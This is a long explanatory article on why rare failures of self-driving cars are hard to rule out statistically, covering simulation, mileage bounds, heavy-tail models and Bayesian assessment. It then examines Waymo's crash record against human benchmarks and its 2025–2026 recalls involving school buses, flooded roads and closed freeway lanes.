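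In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues used a later version of the method to compare two learned drivers in a car-racing game. The drivers' average scores were almost the same, at 903 and 899, but the first failed catastrophically about 25 times per million runs and the second about 9.5 times. Plain sampling with the same number of runs couldn't reliably tell them apart. This is direct evidence that a good average score can hide a higher rate of catastrophic failure, although driving in a game is much simpler than driving on a street.

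*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a way to turn such results into a safety claim. Testers draw some scenarios from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation, in case they have misjudged where the danger is. They can then calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The limit holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic enough.

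### What a simulator leaves out

Reweighting corrects the bias that engineers introduced on purpose, but not mistakes in their model of ordinary traffic. A situation that the model leaves out will never appear in the simulation. In the freeway test, all the other road users were cars, so no run could have included a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between modelled and real conditions could make people overconfident in a system.

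Sinha and colleagues also showed that a small change in conditions can make a system fail. Other researchers had mathematically proved that a neural network could get a simulated car up a hill from any starting position in a certain range, provided that the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the network failed about 16 times in a million runs.

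Adding more situations helps only if the simulator represents them well. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies on finding and generating difficult scenarios. It lists recurring problems with the realism of scenarios, the behaviour of other road users and the gap between simulated and real conditions.

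The danger score also affects which crashes a test finds. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which made the search favour sideswipes over front and rear collisions. They also ended each run at the first impact. A test that stops there could have predicted the Cruise car's collision with the pedestrian in San Francisco, but not that the car would then drag her 20 feet.

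## Why test driving cannot rule out rare failures

Public roads include the situations that simulators leave out, but driving there may not prove that a company's cars are safe, because fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. A test fleet could be several times more dangerous than human drivers and still drive for years without killing anyone. Statisticians can calculate how many miles without a fatal crash it would take to rule out that level of danger.

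### The 3/n rule

Suppose a car has the same small chance, λ, of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is then very nearly exp(−λ*n*). To put a 95% confidence limit on λ, testers find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Solving exp(−λ*n*) = 0.05 gives λ*n* ≈ 3, so after *n* miles with no deaths:

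95% upper bound on the death rate ≈ 3/*n*

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this reasoning to American roads, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

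The 95% means that a car more dangerous than a human driver would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. It doesn't mean that the car has a 95% chance of being as safe as a human driver. Good cars can easily fail this test, because a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have about three deaths in that distance on average, and one twice as safe would still have a 78% chance of at least one. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

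Estimating the death rate, or showing an improvement on human drivers, takes much longer. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles. These are the figures that Kalra and Paddock give, at 95% confidence:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
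| Its own rate, to within 20%, if it is about the same as the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the second row is so much larger because counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, while 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance. If the cars were 5% safer than people instead of 20%, the same hundred cars would need to drive 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years.

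Regulators could judge driverless cars by their crashes and injuries instead of deaths, and get an answer in months or a few years. But this shows little about deaths unless the proportion of crashes that are fatal is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers, and it may not be, since software makes different mistakes.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could establish its cars' safety by test driving before releasing them to the public. When they wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles, but it had to open its service to the public to reach that number.

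### What has to stay the same

The 3/n rule applies only if the vehicle and the statistics of its driving conditions stay the same, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. In real fleets, the vehicles change, and so do the conditions as the fleets move into new cities and new weather. A clean record in dry Phoenix is weak evidence of how safely a fleet will drive in Boston snow.

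Companies also keep updating their software, and strictly speaking, every update restarts the count of test miles. A fleet that drove 10 million miles between updates could then never show that its death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, which is more than 27 times the human rate. In practice, the earlier miles are still some evidence, but how much depends on how sure the engineers are that the update broke nothing, and those miles can't show whether it did.

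One possible solution is to extrapolate from the trend in past failures. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 528 disengagements (occasions when a human test driver took over) from 51 months of Waymo's tests. They compared several standard models of how software failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, and corrected each model for its past errors. Their best estimate was that the cars would typically go 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. Such forecasts help a company plan its tests, but the researchers advise against using them to claim that a car is safe. If the latest update has made the car much worse, the forecast will not change until the next failure, which for fatal crashes could be tens of millions of miles later.

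The human benchmark also changes. American roads had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 rate. Kalra and Paddock treated the benchmark as fixed and exactly known, so their figures are minimums.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Software engineers had found this limit more than twenty years earlier. Some critical systems in civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

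In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini expressed the limit as a formula. If an observer knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance that it will last as long again is therefore 50%, so the observer must watch a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

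At 25 mph, the death rate for human drivers is about one death per 3.7 million hours. That is roughly 270 times as frequent as one failure in a billion hours, so cars have an easier target. A large fleet can drive that many hours, which is why the 275-million-mile target is within reach.

A system may be safe enough long before anyone can prove it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which contained complex software and reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for that reliability came from years of ordinary use.

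In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the same two researchers wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt was then whether the simulation could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, explaining that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford.

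### The heavy tail ceiling

Companies also use test driving to find faults, fix them, and then drive more to find others. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that this process might never make cars acceptably safe if there are enough different kinds of rare surprises.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that the car meets hazard *i* at a rate of λ*ᵢ* per mile, fails the first time, and never fails on that hazard again because engineers fix it. The probability that the fleet has not yet met hazard *i* after *T* miles is exp(−λ*ᵢT*). Only the hazards it has not met can still cause failures, so the expected failure rate is:

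remaining failure rate = the sum of λ*ᵢ* × exp(−λ*ᵢT*) over all hazards

Now compare two imaginary worlds. One has 10 hazards, each of which a car meets once in a million miles. The other has 100,000 hazards, each of which it meets once in 10 billion miles. In both worlds an untested car fails once every 100,000 miles, but further driving has very different results:

| Miles driven by the fleet | Miles per failure with 10 hazards | Miles per failure with 100,000 hazards |
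|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 272,000 | 100,010 |
| 10 million | 2.2 billion | 100,100 |
| 1 billion | Practically no failures | 110,500 |
| 10 billion | Practically no failures | 272,000 |

After 10 million miles, engineers in the first world have almost certainly fixed every hazard. Engineers in the second have fixed about 100 of 100,000. Their car is only 0.1% better, even though they have had ten times as many failures to fix as engineers in the first world.

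*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, makes the same point with larger numbers. In its example, a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles, and a company tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the company will have seen each about ten times. If there are 100,000, it will have seen about 1% of them, and fixing those will increase the distance between surprises to only 1.01 million miles.

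The 3/n rule applies to the total failure rate, however many hazards contribute to it, so it still holds when there is a long tail of rare hazards. Test driving can therefore show that a fleet's cars are safe even if they never encounter most hazards. The long tail matters when the cars are not yet safe enough, because finding and fixing one fault at a time then lowers the failure rate very slowly.

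A company can get some idea of which case applies from its own records. In the model, the remaining failure rate equals the rate at which new kinds of failure appear. If engineers are still seeing new kinds as often as they did at the start, most of the rare kinds are still undiscovered.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that every fix works. Koopman notes in his more recent essay that retraining a car on a known problem may not solve it. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse this could make a system. Engineers can be confident in a fix only after running the software for a long time, so they face the original problem again.

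The model is too pessimistic in assuming that each fix removes only one hazard. Suppose each fix in the second world also removed 999 related hazards. After 10 million miles, the failure rate would have fallen by 63% instead of 0.1%. Some real fixes also remove many hazards at once. Uber's fix for lost tracking histories, for example, applied to every object that the software could not classify reliably, including kinds that no engineer had thought of. Koopman similarly recommends that engineers use the surprises they have seen to imagine whole classes of others, and build cars that can detect when something is unfamiliar.

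The usual alternative to waiting for surprises is to test difficult scenarios. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that neither approach is always better. Testers who choose their own scenarios may find many faults, but some might cause a failure only once in thousands of years, while ordinary driving tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. Testers also can't get a failure rate from a list of passed scenarios unless they weight each one by how often it happens, as rare-event simulation does. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports using related search methods on commercial planning software, which fails much less often than the simple driver models researchers usually test.

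### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) use "curse of rarity" to mean that the important events are so rare that most of the available data contain little information about them. Rare situations already have little effect on standard training, and Liu and Feng add that ordinary driving data can drown out the little information the rare examples contain.

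A neural network learns through many small adjustments. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network, and averages the results to get the gradient. In Liu and Feng's model, examples of uneventful driving have no overall effect on how the network handles danger, but each one pushes it slightly in a random direction. Dangerous examples push it consistently towards safer behaviour. If only one example in a million is dangerous, the random pushes overwhelm the useful ones.

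Liu and Feng proved that, under their assumptions, the variance of the gradient (a measure of its random error) is at least 1/ρ times as large as it would be if the program ignored the uneventful examples, where ρ is the proportion of examples that are dangerous. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large. Doubling the number of examples halves the variance, so the developers would need at least a million times as much data to get an equally precise gradient.

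The proof assumes that dangerous and uneventful examples produce adjustments of about the same size. Liu and Feng think this is realistic early in training, when the network's settings are still mostly random. But developers can penalize crashes heavily so that dangerous examples produce much larger adjustments, which reduces the disadvantage. The factor of a million is better read as an illustration than as a measurement of any real system.

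One remedy is to train only on the dangerous examples, but engineers first have to decide which ones those are. The network needs examples of both crashes and near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful driving, with only the last few seconds worth learning from.

The number of possible situations makes rare failures harder to rule out. If ten features of a scene can each take ten values, there are ten billion combinations, and a real street has far more than ten features. Rare-event simulation can become much less accurate as the number of features grows. Liu and Feng say this is why most such tests use short scenes with few other road users, as in the freeway simulation with five other cars.

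Liu and Feng say the root cause of the safety problem in driverless cars is the rarity of dangerous events in complicated surroundings. That claim is too strong for the Tempe crash and the two Tesla crashes in Florida, where the hazards were not especially unusual. Rarity better explains why progress slows once engineers have dealt with the common mistakes.

### Evidence from before the road test

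Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before test driving begins. Researchers at City, University of London, and their colleagues have tried to include that knowledge by using Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives.

When failures are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the assessor's starting beliefs, which nobody can justify in detail. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor only for the car's design goal, how confident the assessor is that the car meets it, and the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. They then consider every set of starting beliefs that fits this information and use the most pessimistic one, a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

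In their main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets this goal. Let *p* be the human death rate per mile and ε the goal, which is *p*/100. Rearranging their result gives the number of miles without a death that would make the assessor 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human:

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

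The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. The formula gives these distances:

| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

A company therefore needs a quarter of the miles that Kalra and Paddock require if it has strong evidence from before the road test, but nearly twice their figure if that evidence is weak.

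Most of the confidence in the 69-million-mile case comes from the starting belief. The assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and the test miles only make them 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who started out 95% sure of that would need no test miles.

Such a belief is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, that can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers could check it with conventional methods. Koopman recommends a similar design in his 2018 slides, in which a simple "checker" monitors an untrusted "doer". But he also says perception is uniquely difficult to assure, and a checker can't save a pedestrian whom no part of the car has detected.

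A later study by the City group, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), acknowledges that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining confidence in software before people use it. Zhao and colleagues' method makes good use of prior evidence, but that evidence has to come from other sources, and they describe the problem of justifying strong enough starting beliefs as unsolved.

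Conservative inference can also require far more driving after a death. Suppose a company's fleet has had 43 deaths, and the company wants to show that the fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts with all failure rates equally likely requires 6.4 billion miles, and the conservative one requires 79 billion. Under the conservative calculation's pessimistic starting beliefs, a car that meets its design goal would almost never kill anyone, so every death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. The conservative calculation also cannot support a claim that the car is safer than its original design goal, however many failure-free miles it drives.

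The method also depends on good records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that either lets a car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when nothing is wrong or by missing a real danger. If a company's log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. When the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to tell whether the monitor failed.

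If nobody can prove a car safe before it goes into service, a company can still limit the risk by expanding gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a version of this called confidence bootstrapping, proposed by Bishop and colleagues, in which the company uses a small fleet's driving record to justify the next, larger stage. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death has, with no other evidence, a 91% chance of driving the next 10 million without one, but only a 50% chance of driving the next 100 million without one. Smaller steps let a company stop sooner if something goes wrong, although the people on the road are still taking part in the test.

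### What the tail looks like

How much this matters for a real car depends on how many hazards there are and how often each occurs. Koopman did not claim to know this, and he put a question mark in the title of one of his 2018 slides, "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

Some of the best evidence comes from ordinary software, where engineers have counted individual faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao and colleagues (2025) put the share at over 60% for large IBM systems. By either figure, many faults were far too rare for ordinary testing to find.

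Littlewood and Strigini also analysed failures in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times the expected time to the next failure. The system was still improving, but each improvement took proportionally more testing because the most frequent faults had shown up first.

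Even if the tail doesn't contain thousands of faults, finding them through testing can take too long. In one of six small experimental programs that Butler and Finelli examined, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level, which is much faster progress than in Koopman's second example. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove only 23 faults to meet the aircraft standard, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

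Waymo's disengagements became less frequent as testing went on, so at least some of the causes were common enough for engineers to find and fix. But disengagements are poor evidence about the rarest failures, because they happen thousands of times as often as human drivers have fatal crashes. They can also become less frequent because test drivers trust the car more.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured a different tail: large deviations from a vehicle's predicted acceleration. They trained a neural network to predict acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with the likely size of its own error, and compared the predictions with recordings of human drivers and automated vehicles in the United States, Europe and China. Many traffic simulators assume that such deviations follow a bell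 curve, in which very large ones almost never happen. They found that a shifted power law fitted better. Under this law, the proportion of deviations larger than *s* is (1 + *s*/*a*)^(1/*k*), where *a* is positive and *k* is negative. This proportion falls much more slowly than it would under a bell curve as *s* grows.

With a bell curve, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, but with the power law they had 3.1 per million miles, fairly close to the real figure of about 2. This is good evidence that engineers who assume a bell curve will underestimate sudden braking and swerving.

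The result from Chen and colleagues is much weaker evidence for the heavy tail ceiling, because they measured how far vehicles strayed from a prediction and did not count different kinds of hazard. The same hazard could produce thousands of large deviations. The values of *k* also varied greatly between datasets, so some tails were far heavier than others.

Some of the deviations may also reflect the prediction more than the driving. On average, deviations of more than five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve implied. If that was a standard bell curve, about 4% of all the measurements were this extreme. Events that common can't all be rare dangers, and the network's estimates of its own error may have been too low.

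A more direct test would track how often a large fleet meets new kinds of hazard as its mileage grows. Even that would not show whether the cars are safe enough, because most encounters with new hazards don't kill anyone. Suppose a fleet in the world of 100,000 hazards never improves beyond one failure every 100,000 miles. If one failure in 10,000 is fatal, the fleet will have one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the 2013 human rate. If one in 100 is fatal, its death rate will be about nine times the human rate. The share of failures that are fatal depends on whether the car slows down, stops or carries on when it meets something it was never trained to handle.

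## Driverless fleets on the road: crash rates and repeated failures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Over that distance, they were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. But since September 2025, they have also driven past stopped school buses, onto a flooded road and into closed freeway lanes, and they kept entering closed lanes after Waymo installed a fix.

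### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo publishes its crash data on a website, along with a human benchmark, which is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. It calculates the benchmark in four steps:

1. Count human crashes. Waymo takes police records from the areas where it operates and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, excluding freeways.
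2. Divide by distance. It divides the number of vehicles in those crashes by the total miles that such vehicles drove.
3. Allow for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to match. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.
4. Adjust for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.

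Waymo has a good reason to count vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but its rate would look twice as high if it were compared with one crash per 200 miles.

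For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports that NHTSA requires from every company running an automated driving system. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles. The comparison therefore excludes a collision between two other cars, even if a Waymo's odd behaviour caused it.

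### The crash record through June 2026

Waymo publishes the percentage reduction for each type of crash and the number of crashes avoided. The approximate counts in this table follow from those two figures.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

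The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes is imprecise because it is based on only three crashes. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For all injury crashes, the same method gives a range of 79% to 85%.

A few missing records could also change the serious-injury figure. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get a report in time. If three of the unknown cases were serious, the count would double and the reduction would fall to 90%, which would still be large.

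Nearly half of the avoided injury crashes are collisions between vehicles at intersections. Human drivers would have had about 404 of these, and Waymo's cars had 15. Waymo's cars also had seven pedestrian injury crashes, compared with an expected 93, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72. But in January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo struck and injured a child near a school (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

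Waymo's fleet does least well in rear-end crashes. It had 88 with injuries, almost half of its injury crashes, compared with 169 expected of human drivers. Waymo's published totals don't show how often its car was the one in front. The self-driving cars in Cummings's 2023 comparison did not do better than human drivers in rear-end crashes, but that comparison covered several companies and included crashes without injuries.

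The method has been peer-reviewed. Kusano and colleagues (2025), writing for Waymo in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, applied it to 56.7 million rider-only miles and broke the results down by type of crash. They found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, and the reduction is still 96% now that the fleet has driven nearly five times as far.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has a stake in these results, but it lets outsiders download the data and repeat the calculation. A company can also be penalized for misreporting crashes to NHTSA, as Cruise was. Reviewers and outside analysts still depend on Waymo to report its crashes and miles accurately.

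The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. In July 2026 it reported that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo lists IIHS among its research partners, but insurers have good reason to want accurate crash rates.

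IIHS and Waymo report conflicting results for individual cities. The next table compares Waymo's injury figures with the IIHS results in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction by Waymo's figures | Reduction in crashes by IIHS's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
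| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |

Of these three cities, San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's figures and the smallest in IIHS's. The two analyses cover different crashes and periods, so they needn't match, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is about the same in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and the reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. If the true human rate in San Francisco were half that benchmark, the reduction would be 80% instead of 90%.

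CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) also singled out Austin as an exception to the favourable IIHS result, but Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. This is a fair reason to distrust the exact percentages, but a weaker reason to doubt that the fleet crashes less often overall, because Waymo and IIHS both found a large reduction.

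Correcting for unreported crashes raises human drivers' injury crash rate by almost half, but Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes without that correction.

Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober or attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, added a stricter benchmark when it compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

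Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the effect of removing drunk and distracted drivers is still unknown. That effect matters because Waymo's rides often replace taxi trips, and taxi drivers are usually sober. No public figures are good enough to compare Waymo with taxi drivers directly.

Driverless cars also make some trips with nobody inside to be hurt, which probably lowers Waymo's injury figures a little. Empty trips can't explain most of the difference, because an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the seat, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

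The comparison also covers a limited set of conditions. None of the cities in it gets much snow, and Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so the results apply to surface streets and can't show whether its cars are safe on freeways, from which California has now barred them.

The totals also cover every version of the software used since driverless service began. Waymo groups the versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it uses other tests to check each release. A new update can therefore be bad even when the fleet's long-term record is good. The fleet's school-bus failures began with such an update.

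Cheap driverless rides might lead people to travel more, which would increase their exposure to crashes. Waymo responds that total driving would have to rise by over 80% to cancel the safety benefit, but this doesn't follow from its crash rates. Waymo's cars have 18% of the human injury rate, so they would have to drive more than five and a half miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. Waymo's case is therefore stronger than it claims, provided that the rides replace human driving, since trips that nobody would otherwise have made only add risk.

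None of this shows how safe other companies' cars are. NHTSA collects crash reports from all of them, but calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how many miles the cars drove and where. A company with few reported crashes may have driven very little. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, has praised Waymo for publishing its mileage and where its cars drove, and said he hopes its competitors will follow.

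### Too few miles to compare deaths

At the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven just under 275 million miles, the distance that Kalra and Paddock's bound requires without a death. It was driving millions of miles a week, so it must have passed that distance soon afterwards.

However, the fleet's record includes one death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The death counts even though the Waymo was stopped, because the human death rate also includes deaths that a particular driver could not have prevented. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, so the fleet does not yet meet the bound.

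Human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance, so a count of one is weak evidence. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for Waymo, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

Waymo gathered indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are consistent with the large reduction in serious injuries, but simulated driving may not match driving on real roads. The study also included only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only software would make.

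### School buses and flooded roads

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the lights go off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on after stopping or slowing down for such buses, while children might still be crossing.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a courtesy rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The rule had caused no trouble with school buses until a Waymo update dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

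The first known case was on 22 September, about a week after the update had reached most of the fleet. Between then and mid-November, police issued 12 citations that Waymo knew of. Its engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November the company had installed new software in all 3,067 affected cars. Waymo reported no collisions.

School buses are common and easy to see, and the cars had usually begun to respond correctly. The failure came from two parts of the software that had worked tolerably well until an engineer changed one of them. As in the Cruise dragging, a rule meant to be considerate became dangerous when the software misclassified the situation.

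The problem continued after the fix. WIRED reported in March 2026 that a school district had tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses but had not succeeded. In November 2026, Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) still listed school buses in Austin among the concerns of local officials and federal regulators. Either the new software missed some cases of the original fault or a different fault was producing the same behaviour.

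People also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on a recall. But these drivers are usually impatient or not paying attention. It would be strange for a person to stop properly, watch the lights flash, and then drive on as a courtesy to the bus.

The flooding recall followed a single incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Unlike the software in Koopman's flooded-road example, Waymo's car recognised the hazard, but its response was too weak.

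Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. It had no permanent fix when it filed the report in May, so it changed the maps and weather rules to keep the cars off fast roads that might flood, in effect shrinking their operational design domain. This can be a quick and sensible precaution, but it relies on people to predict where the water will be, and it doesn't make the cars stop when those predictions are wrong.

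### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and by April 2026 its cars were driving into roadworks. The events up to June in this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and most of the later ones come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
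| 11 April | A car passes ramp-closure signs and enters a planned work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | The same thing happens five more times in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
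| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a closed part of Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| By 21 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Potter dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but 9 November fits better with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which places the incident in the week before 17 November.

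According to Waymo, the software in the spring incidents either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which could make a gap between cones look like the better option. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a point where several lanes merged.

The June software addressed both causes. It improved the car's recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it seemed to be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for avoiding planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had already entered one. These changes were aimed at a whole class of situations, but at least 11 more incidents followed.

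The fix may still have helped. There were 13 known entries in April and May and 11 in October and early November, but Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period. If they drove three times as far in the autumn, the rate fell by more than two-thirds. Even so, the cars kept making a mistake that Waymo had identified, studied and tried to correct. The heavy tail ceiling model's assumption that every repair works was too optimistic here.

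Many of the failures also happened together. Of the 24 known entries, 15 fell on three days, when several cars with the same software met roadworks in the same region. If a human driver misreads a closure, the driver behind may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the error until somebody notices and reroutes them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued an order after the Burlingame incident and another the next day, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Austin and Miami.

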